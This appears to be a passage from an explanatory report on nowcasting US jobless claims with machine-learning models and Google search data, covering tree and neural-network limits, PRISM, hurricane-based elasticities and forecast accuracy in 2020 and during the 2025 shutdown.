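A regression tree cannot predict a value above the highest one in its training data, which was a severe limit for jobless claims in 2020. Between 1998 and 2019, the highest weekly count of initial claims before seasonal adjustment was 956,791, in January 2009, according to the Department of Labor (2010). In the week ending 4 April 2020, it counted 6,211,399. A tree fitted to the 1998–2019 counts would have predicted at least 84 percent too few claims for that week, regardless of the values of its predictors.

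Refitting the tree every week would have helped, but its prediction for the release of 9 April 2020 would still have been far too low. Just before that release, the three highest adjusted counts since 1998 were 6,648,000, 3,307,000 and 665,000. If each leaf must hold at least three weeks of data, the highest possible prediction is the average of these counts, 3,540,000. The published figure was 6,606,000.

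A common remedy is to have the tree predict the percentage change in claims instead of their level, then apply that change to the latest count. This would have allowed an accurate prediction for the peak in the week ending 4 April, when raw claims rose only about 3 percent from 6,015,821. But the tree still could not have accurately predicted the start of the surge, when adjusted claims rose almost twelvefold, from 282,000 to 3,307,000, in the week ending 21 March. The largest weekly rise in the year before that was 34 percent, and a tree that predicted another rise of that size would have put claims at about 377,000.

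Another remedy is to replace the average in each leaf with a small linear regression, as in the "macroeconomic random forest" of *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest* (2020). In the invented example, a least-squares line through the three high-search weeks rises by 920 claims for each point of the index and predicts about 492,000 claims at an index of 300, instead of 260,000. The prediction is no longer capped, but it extends a line fitted to three weeks far beyond the data. The actual method therefore adds a mild ridge penalty and gives some weight to the periods just before and after those in the leaf.

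Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested both remedies on hours worked in the UK, predicting the growth rate one month ahead. In the first nine months of 2020, the four forests with linear regressions in their leaves had errors 0.83 to 0.88 times those of an AR model. The ratios for the other nonlinear models, including ordinary forests and boosted trees, were 1.02 to 1.22, and the linear models with many predictors did even worse. For this series, switching to growth rates was not enough, and forests beat the AR model only when they included the linear regressions. Nine months are very little evidence, though, and an improvement of 12 to 17 percent is small compared with the shock.

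The range limit can also prevent absurd predictions. UK employment fell only mildly in 2020 because the government supported jobs. A ridge regression, the most accurate model for employment before the pandemic, predicted a collapse, while a random forest was the most accurate for predictions two and three months ahead.

### Neural networks

A feed-forward neural network passes the predictors through one or more layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero:

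h = max(0, w_0 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + …)

The output layer is a linear regression on the last hidden layer's values. For example, suppose a network has one input, a search index x, and two neurons, h_1 = max(0, x) and h_2 = max(0, x − 50), and predicts claims in thousands as 200 + 0.5 h_1 + 3 h_2. It predicts 220,000 claims when the index is 40 and 260,000 when it is 60. Each extra point of the index adds 500 claims below 50 and 3,500 above it. More neurons add more bends to the curve, and with enough of them a single layer can approximate any smooth curve.

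Unlike a tree, such a network can predict values more extreme than any in its training data. When its inputs go beyond that data, its predictions continue in a straight line, but the slope depends on the few most extreme weeks in the past. In the UK test, the neural network largely missed the fall in hours worked, although it had been the best model for that series before the pandemic. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues think this was probably because it had no separate linear part.

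To train a network, the computer starts with random weights, makes predictions for a small batch of weeks and calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the error and moves on to the next batch. Borup and colleagues used batches of 32 weeks and went through the data 700 times.

Their one-layer network had 104 neurons and 722 inputs, or about 75,000 weights for 520 weeks of claims. They added a lasso penalty on the weights and averaged ten training runs with different random starting points. Aboutorabi (2024), in *Nowcasting R&D Expenditures*, argues that so many weights need not be harmful, because in some settings the error on new data rises as a model grows, then falls again once the model is large enough to fit the past data perfectly. This pattern is called double descent. Whether it holds for a few hundred weeks of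 claims would need to be tested.

A feed-forward network treats each week's predictors as a separate case. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network reads the weeks in order and carries a memory from one to the next:

memory_t = f_t × memory_(t−1) + i_t × new_t

signal_t = o_t × tanh(memory_t)

Here new_t is a value between −1 and 1 that the network computes from the latest data. The gates f_t, i_t and o_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the result to pass on. tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose the memory is 0.5. In a calm week the gates might be f = 0.9 and i = 0.1, so a new value of 0.2 changes the memory to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47. If searches surge, the gates might switch to f = 0.2 and i = 0.9, so a new value of 1 changes the memory to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.

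The gate f_t is similar to the coefficient φ in an AR model, except that it changes with the data. An LSTM can therefore discard past information quickly when conditions change, if its training data contain similar changes. It needs about four times as many weights as a simple network with memory, which is a lot to estimate from a single economic series. Because tanh never exceeds 1, a standard LSTM's predictions eventually level off, though not necessarily at the highest past outcome. Large pretrained forecasting models are also neural networks, but their developers train them on many unrelated series.

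### Averages of several models

Researchers often average these models' predictions because they don't know in advance which model will be the most accurate. If one prediction is 30 too high and another is 10 too low, their average is 10 too high. The averaged prediction has a squared error of 100, while the two models' squared errors average 500. The squared error of an equal-weighted average is never higher than the average of the models' squared errors, but it can be higher than the best model's.

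These are the relative errors of Borup and colleagues for backcasts made on the Monday before the release, from January 2015 to August 2020, against an AR model:

| Model | Raw claims | Adjusted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.497 | 0.454 |
| Elastic net | 0.481 | 0.517 |
| Neural network, one layer | 0.383 | 0.535 |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.368 | 0.537 |
| Neural network, three layers | 0.554 | 0.605 |
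| Average of all five | 0.434 | 0.502 |

The two-layer network was the best single model for raw claims and the lasso was fourth, but their ranks were reversed for adjusted claims. For both series, the average was close to the top and a third layer made the network less accurate. These ratios depend heavily on the pandemic weeks, since none of the models was significantly better than the AR model when claims were at their pre-pandemic average. *Mixed-frequency machine learning* (Borup, Rapach and Schütte, 2023), the journal version of the study, kept the combination of linear models, neural networks and averages.

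### Validation in time order, and refitting

Every method above has settings that fitting does not determine, such as λ in the lasso or the learning rate in boosting. For forests, *Macroeconomic Predictions using Payments Data and Machine Learning* (2022) lists the number of trees, their maximum depth and the smallest group that the computer may divide. Researchers usually choose these settings by validation, which means fitting the model with several values, comparing the errors on data they held back, and keeping the value with the lowest error.

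In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the past data into five parts, fit the model on four and predict the fifth, and repeat this until each part has had its turn. If they assign weeks to the parts at random, most of the held-back weeks have close neighbours in the data used for fitting. Claims change little from week to week, so the test is too easy and tends to favour a model that is too complex. Babii and colleagues therefore made each part a continuous block of time. A stricter method uses only earlier data to predict later data:

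| Fit on | Validate on |
|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | 2011 |
| 2005–2011 | 2012 |
| 2005–2012 | 2013 |
| 2005–2013 | 2014 |

The researcher picks the setting with the lowest average error over the four validation years, refits the model on 2005 to 2014 and starts the out-of-sample test in 2015. This scheme has drawbacks because its first fits use little data and it never validates on the early years. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used ordinary cross-validation, citing an earlier comparison on economic data in which it did at least as well as a time-ordered scheme. Borup and colleagues chose λ with a formula that weighs the fit against the number of coefficients and needs no held-back data. With any of these methods, a λ that correctly suppresses noisy searches in calm years may suppress useful ones in a crisis.

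Models also need refitting as new data arrive. Borup and colleagues refitted theirs every week on a rolling window, dropping the oldest week whenever they added a new one. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues refitted every month on an expanding window, which keeps all the old data. Keeping the old data makes estimates more stable but slower to adapt after a structural break.

Once the data included the third week of March 2020, weekly refitting sharply increased the number of predictors that the lasso selected for the claims models and made the search terms far more important. A single week can have this effect because the models minimize squared errors, so in a 520-week window, one miss of three million outweighs 519 misses of 10,000 each. March 2020 stays in that window until March 2030. Refitting could not help with the first week of the surge, because no earlier week in the data resembled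 it.

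## How well do Google searches track jobless claims in ordinary times?

Google searches help a little in nowcasting jobless claims in ordinary times. In the cleanest long test, from 2017 to 2019, adding them to a good model cut its error by about 10 percent. Without searches, the model's error was already 45 percent lower than the naive forecast's, largely because the model accounted for the seasonal pattern in claims.

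### What the search index measures

Google does not publish how many people search for a term. Its Google Trends website provides an index instead, which Grybauskas, Pilinkienė and colleagues (2023), in *Nowcasting Unemployment Using Neural Networks and Multi-Dimensional Google Trends Data*, describe with two formulas:

share = searches for the term / all searches in the same place and period

index = 100 × share / largest share in the downloaded period

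Google rounds the result to a whole number and sets it to zero if too few people searched for the term. Google also calculates it from a sample of searches, which adds some noise.

The index for a given week depends on which other weeks are in the download. Suppose 2 in every 10,000 searches are for "unemployment" in an ordinary week, and 5 in 10,000 in the busiest week. The ordinary week has an index of 40, and a 5 percent rise in searches lifts it to 42. If the download also includes a crisis week with 40 in 10,000, the ordinary week's index is only 5. The same 5 percent rise makes it 5.25, which Google rounds to 5, so the rise disappears. Grybauskas and colleagues found indexes this low in a download that ran from March 2017 to March 2022, where "unemployment" averaged only 4 to 8 points before the pandemic.

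Benefit filings show up in Google search data because people who lose a job usually have to find out where and how to apply. Many of them search in the week they file, days before the official count comes out. *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM* uses the 25 terms that Google Trends listed as most closely related to "unemployment". Twelve are general, such as "file unemployment", and 13 include the name of a state, such as "texas unemployment".

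Not all of these searches lead to a new claim. People who already receive benefits may search for "unemployment login" or "unemployment extension", and a student may look up "unemployment rate" for an essay. A model therefore has to learn which terms are useful, and those terms can change over time.

### From two search series to automatic selection

In 2009, Hyunyoung Choi and Hal Varian of Google made one of the first attempts to track jobless claims with search data. They added search data for "Jobs" and "Welfare & Unemployment" to an autoregressive model, which predicts claims from their own past values. According to Grybauskas and colleagues, this reduced the mean absolute error (the average size of the misses) on data not used to fit the model by 15.7 percent in the long-term version and 12.9 percent in the short-term one.

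Choosing two series by hand is easy, but choosing among dozens of terms is not. Steven Scott and Varian automated the choice in 2013 with Bayesian structural time series (BSTS). This method divides claims into parts:

claims = trend + seasonal effect + β1 × search 1 + β2 × search 2 + … + error

The trend's level and slope can drift a little each week, and the seasonal effects roughly cancel out over a year. Scott and Varian selected search terms with a "spike-and-slab" prior. Before the model is fitted to the data, this prior gives each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero (the spike) and spreads the rest over a range of other values (the slab).

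For example, suppose a term has a 20 percent prior chance of belonging in the model, so the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the past data are 16 times as likely with the term as without it, the odds become 0.25 × 16 = 4, which is a probability of 80 percent. The nowcast then averages over models with and without the term, giving 80 percent of the weight to those that include it, whereas a lasso either keeps the term or drops it.

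### How PRISM works

PRISM (Penalized Regression with Inferred Seasonality Module) predicts raw claims, whose seasonal swings can be much larger than any change caused by the economy. For instance, the Department of Labor's raw count rose from 216,081 to 238,766 between the weeks ending 1 and 8 November 2025, while the seasonally adjusted count fell from 229,000 to 228,000.

PRISM first estimates the seasonal pattern from the latest 700 weeks of claims, or more than 13 years, using a standard procedure called STL. STL alternates between estimating the seasonal component and the trend. For the seasonal component, it subtracts its current estimate of the trend and smooths the values for the same week across different years. For the trend, it subtracts the seasonal component from the original series and smooths the rest. It gives unusual weeks less weight. PRISM then subtracts the seasonal component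 from raw claims to get its own seasonally adjusted series.

The next step is a linear regression:

claims_t = μ + Σ α_j × adjusted_(t−j) + Σ δ_j × seasonal_(t−j) + Σ β_i × search_(i,t) + error

The first two sums each cover the previous 52 weeks, and the third covers the current week's index for each of the 25 search terms. With the constant μ, there are 130 coefficients, but PRISM fits them on only 156 weeks. It therefore uses a lasso penalty, with a strength chosen by cross-validation. From 2008 to 2016, the lasso kept an average of 6.2 search terms a week, although each of the 25 was in the model at some point.

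PRISM also gives recent weeks more influence by multiplying each week's squared error by 0.985 for every week of age. A week from a year ago counts about 46% as much as the current one (0.985^52), and a week from three years ago about 9%. PRISM repeats the whole procedure every week, so it can adapt when people start using different search terms.

PRISM sets its margin of error at 1.96 times the RMSE of its own nowcasts over the past 52 weeks. The resulting ranges should contain the official figure 95 percent of the time, and they did so in 96.6 percent of weeks from 2008 to 2016 and 97.1 percent from 2017 to 2019. But the margin depends only on the past year's errors, so it cannot widen until after a shock has caused a large miss.

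### PRISM's results

The table shows each method's error relative to the naive forecast, which repeats the previous week's raw count. BATS and TBATS are forms of exponential smoothing, which predicts from past values and gives more weight to recent ones. TBATS represents the seasonal pattern with waves, so it can follow more complicated patterns.

| Method | Uses searches | 2007–2016 | 2017–2019 |
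|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Yes | 0.493 | 0.497 |
| PRISM without searches | No | 0.647 | 0.550 |
| BSTS | Yes | 0.588 | 0.921 |
| TBATS | No | 0.711 | 0.699 |
| Seasonal AR model | No | 0.998 | – |
| BATS | No | 1.002 | 1.064 |
| AR model with searches for "jobs" | Yes | 1.281 | – |
| Naive forecast (RMSE in claims) | No | 50,551 | 27,941 |

PRISM was the most accurate method in both periods, and the Diebold-Mariano test indicates that its lead was not due to chance. Some methods that used search data were less accurate than methods that did not. The AR model with "jobs" did worse than the naive forecast, and in 2017 to 2019 BSTS did worse than TBATS. The comparison probably overstates PRISM's advantage somewhat, because PRISM's developers ran BSTS, BATS and TBATS with default settings.

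The years 2017 to 2019 are a cleaner test of PRISM than 2007 to 2016, because its developers chose the discount factor of 0.985 partly because it gave the lowest nowcast error for the earlier period. The later test is still not quite out of sample, since the search terms used for 2017 came from a list that Google Trends generated on 11 January 2018. The developers describe the test as completely out of sample, with the method frozen at the end of 2016.

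Adding searches to PRISM lowered its error by 24 percent in 2007 to 2016 and by 10 percent in 2017 to 2019. Tuning is unlikely to explain most of that difference. With no discounting, the error for the earlier period would have been 0.515 instead of 0.493. PRISM with searches was also about equally accurate in both periods, relative to the naive forecast, while the error without searches fell from 0.647 to 0.550. That error most likely fell because past claims were a better guide in the calm years of 2017 to 2019 than in a decade that included the financial crisis, which left less for the searches to add. PRISM gained much of its lead over the other methods in 2009.

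A 10 percent improvement is also small in absolute terms. From 2017 to 2019, the naive forecast had an RMSE of about 27,900 claims. PRISM reduced this to about 15,400 without search data and 13,900 with it, so the searches account for about a tenth of the total improvement.

The naive forecast is an easy benchmark because it ignores the seasonal pattern. A harder one would convert last week's adjusted figure into a raw count using the current week's official seasonal factor, which is published in advance. PRISM's developers did not test this. The weekly changes in adjusted claims had a root mean square of about 10,800 in the year to mid-November 2025, which is less than PRISM's error in 2017 to 2019. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because they cover different years and only one is based on adjusted claims. But they make it doubtful that PRISM's error would be close to half that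 of the harder benchmark.

### Why searches add less at longer horizons

PRISM can also predict claims one, two or three weeks after the current week. The table shows its relative errors with and without searches:

| Weeks ahead | 2007–2016, with | 2007–2016, without | Reduction | 2017–2019, with | 2017–2019, without | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nowcast) | 0.493 | 0.647 | 24% | 0.497 | 0.550 | 10% |
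| 1 | 0.483 | 0.532 | 9% | 0.442 | 0.454 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.461 | 0.507 | 9% | 0.376 | 0.387 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.470 | 0.524 | 10% | 0.343 | 0.349 | 2% |

The relative errors for 2017 to 2019 fall at longer horizons only because the naive forecast gets worse so quickly. PRISM's own RMSE rises from about 13,900 claims for the nowcast to 16,000 three weeks ahead.

Searches help less in predicting claims for future weeks because they mainly reflect the current week's claims. PRISM's statistical model assumes that people search because they have become unemployed, and that once this week's claims are known, this week's searches add no information about future claims.

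Suppose past claims suggest a figure of 220,000 for this week, with a typical error of 20,000, and Google searches suggest 240,000, with the same typical error. If the errors are unrelated, the best estimate is the average, 230,000, and its typical error is 20,000 / √2 ≈ 14,100. Adding the searches has reduced the typical error by 29 percent.

Now suppose 80 percent of any deviation in claims lasts into the next week, and each week brings new shocks with a typical size of 20,000. The searches' correction of 10,000 shrinks to 8,000 next week and 5,100 in three weeks, while shocks that people can't have searched about yet make up a growing share of the error. The reduction in error falls from 29 percent to 10, 5 and 3 percent over the following three weeks. PRISM's figures show a similar drop after the first week. In 2007 to 2016, the reduction then stayed at about 9 percent, perhaps because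 changes in claims lasted longer during the financial crisis.

### A neural network with 222 search terms

Grybauskas and colleagues tried a much wider set of terms. Unemployment affects people's health, spending and free time, so they reasoned that searches on these subjects might also help predict claims. They collected 222 terms: 97 on lifestyle and spending, 50 on mental health, 35 on jobs and benefits, 25 on leisure, 10 on violence and abuse, and 5 on disasters. They used these terms to predict weekly claims with an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one week to the next.

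Before the pandemic, only 10 of the 222 search terms had correlations with changes in claims stronger than 0.2, and none exceeded 0.3. During the pandemic, 45 exceeded 0.56, and "unemployment" reached about 0.8. Rounding may partly explain the weak pre-pandemic correlation for "unemployment", because it hides small changes in an index that varies only between about 4 and 8. It cannot explain the weak correlations for most of the other terms, whose indexes averaged around 50 points.

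The benchmark was an LSTM that used only the previous week's claims. These are the errors for the last 20 weeks of each period:

| Search terms in the LSTM | RMSE before the pandemic | RMSE in the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,549 | 58,539 |
| "Unemployment" | 7,516 | 84,259 |
| "Assistance", "Anxiety", "Employment Office" | 5,457 | 142,165 |
| "Career Builder", "Luxury Yachts For Sale" | 7,705 | 44,257 |

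Adding the search term "unemployment" lowered the error in estimates of jobless claims by only 0.4 percent in calm weeks. The combination of search terms that worked best in those weeks lowered the error by 28 percent, but it more than doubled the error in the pandemic. The combination that worked best in the pandemic did slightly worse in calm weeks than using no search terms.

These large gains are weak evidence because Grybauskas and colleagues chose the terms by their scores on the same 20 weeks they used for the test. If 222 useless terms each had a 5 percent chance of appearing to help, about 11 would. In the pre-pandemic search, 15 terms brought the error below 7,400. Some may be useful, but finding out which would take an out-of-sample test.

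Results that involved less selection were much worse. When the researchers combined all 35 job-related terms into one series, the pre-pandemic error was 6 percent higher than with no search data. A more complex LSTM, meant to handle extreme weeks, had a pre-pandemic error between 7,828 and 7,832 whichever search terms were used, so the terms seem to have had almost no effect on its predictions.

### The shutdown of autumn 2025

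The Department of Labor did not publish its weekly claims report during the US government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025, but economists hardly needed nowcasting models to fill the gap. The states kept counting claims and sending them to the department, which posted most of the raw figures online. Banks and news organizations added them up and applied the seasonal factors that the government had published earlier in the year.

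In the week ending 1 November, for example, dividing the official raw count of 216,081 by a factor of about 0.944 gives 229,000 without a model. For states with no data, Bloomberg used the average of the previous four weeks (Ahasan and Niquette, 2025, *US initial jobless claims rose last week, state data suggest*).

Goldman Sachs's estimate for the week ending 4 October is from Bloomberg Law's *US Initial Jobless Claims Rise to 235,000 in Goldman Analysis* (2025). The estimates for the next two weeks are from Bloomberg Law's *US Initial Jobless Claims Fell Last Week, State Data Suggest* (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *US Initial Jobless Claims Rose Last Week, State Data Suggest* (2025). Bloomberg Law published the one for 25 October, and Ahasan and Niquette the one for 1 November. All figures are in thousands of adjusted claims:

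| Week ending | Goldman Sachs | Bloomberg, first estimate | Bloomberg, a week later | Official figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October | 235 | – | 234 | 235 |
| 11 October | 217 | 215 | 220 | 220 |
| 18 October | 227 | 227 | 231 | 232 |
| 25 October | – | 218 | 219 | 220 |
| 1 November | – | 228 | – | 229 |

Bloomberg's first estimates had an RMSE of about 3,700 over the four weeks for which they were available. Repeating the previous week's official figure would have given an RMSE of 12,200, so the relative error was 0.30. A week later, when Bloomberg had more complete data, all its estimates were within 1,000 of the official figure.

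Other estimates were even closer to the official figures. The data company Haver Analytics estimated 224,269 claims for the week ending 27 September, according to Reuters' *US weekly jobless claims rose moderately during last week of September* (2025), and the official figure was 224,000. Mutikani of Reuters reported that Haver, Citigroup, JPMorgan and Nationwide all estimated 229,140 claims for the week ending 1 November. The official figure was 229,000.

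Claims for the week ending 18 October were harder to estimate because data for Tennessee, Massachusetts and Colorado were missing. A Reuters report in The Standard gives estimates from 227,000 (Goldman Sachs) to 232,000 (Citigroup and Nationwide). The three states had about 13,300 raw claims in the week ending 8 November, or 5.6 percent of the national total. A 10 percent error in an economist's guess for them would change the national estimate by only about 1,300, so the missing data probably explain only part of the 5,000 gap between the highest and lowest estimates.

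All these estimates were backcasts, and they show that a statistical model adds little once the states have reported. A model is useful during the week itself and in the few days before the states' counts are available. It would also be useful if the states stopped reporting, which did not happen in 2025.

A search model might have overestimated jobless claims during the shutdown. Federal employees file under a separate programme, which the main claims series leaves out. Their claims rose from 588 at the end of September to 10,062 in the week ending 18 October (Moeller, 2025, *U.S. Initial Unemployment Insurance Claims Decline in Latest Week*). Federal workers who looked up how to file would have raised the search index without raising the main series.

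The shutdown also left a lasting gap in the first-published figures that some researchers use to test models. The Department of Labor released the missing weekly data on 20 November but never issued the seven reports it had skipped.

### What very low claims mean

By late 2026, economists disagreed about what jobless claims measure. The late November count of 181,000 was the lowest since 1969, when the US had about half as many workers. ABC News took the figure as a sign that there were few layoffs.

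Michele Evermore of the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, argues in *Evermore Economic Uncertainty* (2026) that jobless claims are no longer a reliable economic indicator. When she wrote, claims had been below 200,000 for six weeks, which she sees as a sign that unemployment insurance is failing. Erica Groshen, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the economist David Weil expressed similar doubts in Marketplace's *Do jobless claims paint an accurate picture of the labor market?* (2026).

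Their main evidence is the share of unemployed people who receive benefits, which was between 35 and 40 percent until the early 2000s but 24 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Sixteen states have cut the maximum duration of benefits from the traditional 26 weeks, some to as little as 12. Evermore adds that no state's maximum benefit replaces half of an average recipient's previous wage. If benefits are low and end soon, some people who lose their jobs may not bother to apply.

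Ben Ayers, an economist at Nationwide, says in Marketplace's *What to make of recent unemployment data* (2026) that the trend in claims is more informative than the comparison with the 1960s. Thanksgiving lowered the November figure a little, but claims had been falling throughout 2026. Job openings had also risen in recent months. However, the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, and announced job cuts rose 71 percent from October, though employers had still announced far fewer cuts than in 2025.

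The share of unemployed people who receive benefits is an imperfect measure of how many file. Someone who files, receives benefits for 12 weeks and then stays unemployed lowers that share, although their filing still counts as an initial claim. Shorter benefit periods can therefore reduce the share even if every laid-off worker applies.

The timing also supports Ayers on the recent trend. The four-week average of claims fell 13 percent, from 224,250 in mid-November 2025 to 194,000 a year later, while the share receiving benefits has declined by roughly 2 percent a year since the early 2000s. Unless that decline suddenly became much faster, most of the recent fall in claims reflects fewer layoffs. The critics have a stronger case about the level, because two decades of declining coverage make a comparison with 1969 misleading.

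Low coverage does not necessarily make claims harder to nowcast. If fewer laid-off people file, fewer search for how to file, and a model like PRISM can adjust to any change in the relationship between searches and claims as it refits each week. Suppose 100 layoffs used to lead to 50 claims and now lead to 40. A nowcast of 40 claims would be correct, but it would be wrong to infer from it that layoffs had fallen 20 percent.

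## How accurate were nowcasts of jobless claims in spring 2020?

Nowcasts made during the week ending 21 March 2020 missed most of the first surge in jobless claims. Some estimates made a few days later, using a full week of Google search data, were much closer to the official figure. By mid-April claims were falling at a fairly steady rate, and a simple autoregressive (AR) model was about as accurate as any other method.

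These are the first-published counts before seasonal adjustment, as Larson and Sinclair list them:

| Week ending | Raw claims | Change from previous week |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 250,869 | about +25% |
| 21 March | 2,898,392 | × 11.6 |
| 28 March | 5,823,757 | × 2.0 |
| 4 April | 6,203,348 | +7% |
| 11 April | 4,971,820 | −20% |
| 18 April | 4,267,394 | −14% |
| 25 April | 3,489,173 | −18% |
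| 2 May | 2,849,079 | −18% |
| 9 May | 2,345,376 | −18% |
| 16 May | 2,174,298 | −7% |

### Forecasts published at the time

Before the official release on 26 March, private forecasts of jobless claims for the week ending 21 March ranged from 1 million to 4 million, according to *Using the Eye of the Storm to Predict the Wave of Covid-19* (Aaronson, Brave and colleagues, 2020). The official raw count was 2.9 million.

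On Monday 23 March, Williams (2020), in *Forecasting Initial Unemployment Claims Using Google Searches*, a note from the University of Wisconsin, predicted just over 1.6 million. The model was a regression with a single search term and no past claims:

claims = effect of the week of the year + β × searches for "unemployment office" in the same week + error

From January 2004 to mid-March 2020, this model explained about 82 percent of the variation in claims, with an RMSE of 48,000. Then searches for "unemployment office" rose roughly sevenfold in a week, and the model's prediction was 1.3 million claims too low, 27 times its usual error. Williams had warned about extrapolating so far beyond past experience.

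The economists Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Aaron Sojourner combined search data with partial counts of new claims that some state officials were giving to the press, such as the total for Monday and Tuesday. They used these counts to estimate how claims rose with searches for "file for unemployment", and then used searches to estimate claims in the states without reports. Aaronson and colleagues report that the Goldsmith-Pinkham and Sojourner model put raw claims at 3.8 million for the week ending 21 March and 4.7 million for the week after. The first figure was 31 percent too high and the second 19 percent too low. Another version of the model put the second week's claims at 5.5 million, with a range of 5.0 to 6.0 million that contained the official 5.8 million.

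Overloaded state offices may explain some of the overshoot in the first week. If a website crashed on Friday and the applicant got through on Monday, the search happened in one week and the claim in the next.

### Learning from hurricanes

Data from calm years contain little information about how claims respond to an enormous rise in searches. Past recessions are not an ideal guide either, because news about the economy leads people to search for "unemployment" when they don't intend to file. Aaronson and colleagues, including economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago (Chicago Fed), looked for events that destroyed many jobs suddenly in one place, and chose the seven costliest hurricanes to hit the mainland US since 2004: Katrina, Rita, Wilma, Ike, Sandy, Irma and Harvey.

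For each hurricane, they took the worst-affected state and the six months on either side of landfall, and fitted this regression to the weekly data:

ln(state claims / US claims) = α + β × ln(state search index / US search index) + error

Each hurricane has its own α, which accounts for the size of the state. Dividing by the US figures removes whatever affected the whole country, including the usual seasonal pattern. β is an elasticity, the percentage by which claims rise when searches rise 1 percent.

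Their estimate of the elasticity was 1.16, with a standard error of 0.20. When they left out one hurricane at a time, it ranged from 0.98 to 1.24. In a placebo test, they assigned each hurricane to a state it had not hit, such as Harvey to New Jersey. The estimate was then 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

If searches rise sevenfold from a week with 250,869 claims, an elasticity of 1.16 multiplies claims by 7^1.16 = 9.6, to 2.4 million. An elasticity of 0.98 gives 1.7 million, and 1.24 gives 2.8 million. A modest uncertainty about the elasticity β therefore makes the estimate of claims very uncertain when searches jump this much.

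Aaronson and colleagues applied their elasticity to the searches in each state. This table compares the results with the other forecasts, in millions of raw claims:

| Source | Week ending 21 March | Week ending 28 March |
|---|---|---|
| Official figure, first published | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Aaronson and colleagues | 2.9 (range 1.0 to 4.6) | 5.0 (range 4.2 to 6.0) |
| Goldsmith-Pinkham and Sojourner | 3.8 | 4.7 |
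| Williams | 1.6 | – |
| Older search model, fitted on 2014–2019 | 0.27 | 1.7 |

The last row is a version of Choi and Varian's 2009 model. Its prediction for the first week was less than a tenth of the official figure. The hurricane method was so much better probably because its elasticity came from periods when searches and claims had both surged.

The near-perfect result for the first week involved some luck, given that the range ran from 1.0 to 4.6 million. The ranges for individual states were somewhat too narrow, containing about 80 percent of the outcomes instead of the intended 95 percent. Aaronson and colleagues say they made both forecasts before the official releases, but this version of their work is a revision from 16 April, when both figures were known.

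They also found signs of a delay between searching and filing. When they added the previous week's searches to the regression, the elasticity was 0.79 for the current week and 0.64 for the week before, or 1.43 in total. The delay may partly explain why the forecast for the second week was 14 percent too low.

### Does the relationship hold elsewhere?

Two later checks used the same kind of search data. The first, the Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the Correlation Between Google Trends and Initial Unemployment* (2020), covers 42 metropolitan areas in New York, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington from mid-March to the end of May 2020. The economists found an elasticity of 0.91, close to the hurricane estimate, when they followed each area over time, but no clear relationship when they compared areas within the same state and week (−0.20, with a standard error of 0.90).

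With controls for the area and the state's weekly trend, the elasticity was 0.37. The Chicago Fed economists think news and changes in benefit rules may have driven some of the searches. Congress expanded unemployment benefits during these weeks, and people who still had jobs may have looked up the new rules. A national nowcast can still work if news coverage and layoffs rise together, but it will be too high when only news coverage rises.

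*Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?* uses a signal that may suffer less from this problem: the number of active Twitter users who wrote within the past seven days that they had lost their jobs. It turns these counts into daily estimates of weekly claims, weighted by age, gender and state to match the population.

The second check used data from after the pandemic, which might have changed how people search for benefits. *Initial UI Claims and Google Trends in the Post-Pandemic Era* (Chicago Fed, 2023) repeats the hurricane regression with a year of data around Hurricane Ian's landfall in Florida in September 2022. The estimated elasticity is about 1, well within the range for earlier hurricanes in the journal version of the study, *Forecasting unemployment insurance claims in realtime with Google Trends* (Aaronson, Brave and colleagues, 2022).

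The Ian result is evidence that the relationship still held after the pandemic, but it is a fit to one state's past data, not a test of forecasts. But in the national data, claims rose considerably more than searches from October 2022, then gradually fell back towards them. The Chicago Fed economists suggest treating part of that rise with caution, citing reports that fraudulent filings in Massachusetts had inflated the national total.

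### Emergency declarations as an early signal

Larson and Sinclair used differences in when states declared emergencies. Washington was first, on 29 February 2020. Seven states, including California and New York, followed between 4 and 7 March. Another 38 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico declared between 8 and 14 March, and the last four states on 15 or 16 March. If claims follow a similar path after each declaration, figures from the early states can help predict claims in the later ones.

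Their main model is a panel regression, meaning that it pools weekly data from all 52 places:

claims relative to mid-February = β0 + effect of being j weeks from the declaration + error

In one set of estimates, claims were about 17 times their mid-February level one week after the declaration week, 29 times after two weeks and 36 times after three. A state with 4,000 claims in mid-February would have about 66,000, 116,000 and 143,000 claims in those weeks. Larson and Sinclair added up the predictions for all the states and scaled the total by the ratio of actual to fitted claims in the latest published week.

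They compared this panel with four other models. Two used Google searches for "unemployment", one with state data and one with national data. The other two were AR models with three past values, again one for the states and one for the nation. They timed every nowcast for the Thursday of the week in question, just after the official release for the previous week. These are the percentage errors:

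| Week ending | Declarations panel | Searches, states | Searches, national | AR, states | AR, national |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | −20 | −20 | −20 | −16 | −16 |
| 21 March | −90 | −91 | −80 | −92 | −91 |
| 28 March | −27 | −50 | −36 | −78 | −71 |
| 4 April | +4 | +49 | +22 | −55 | −25 |
| 11 April | +16 | +9 | −60 | −15 | +6 |
| 18 April | +4 | +28 | +48 | −9 | −1 |
| 25 April | −14 | +22 | +22 | −1 | +5 |
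| 2 May | +8 | +16 | +30 | +2 | +6 |
| 9 May | +16 | +11 | −14 | +3 | +6 |
| 16 May | +10 | 0 | +26 | −4 | −5 |

No model was useful for the week ending 21 March. The highest of the five nowcasts, from the national search model, was 581,000. The latest claims data available on Thursday 19 March were for the week ending 14 March, and the search data ended that Monday, before most of the layoffs.

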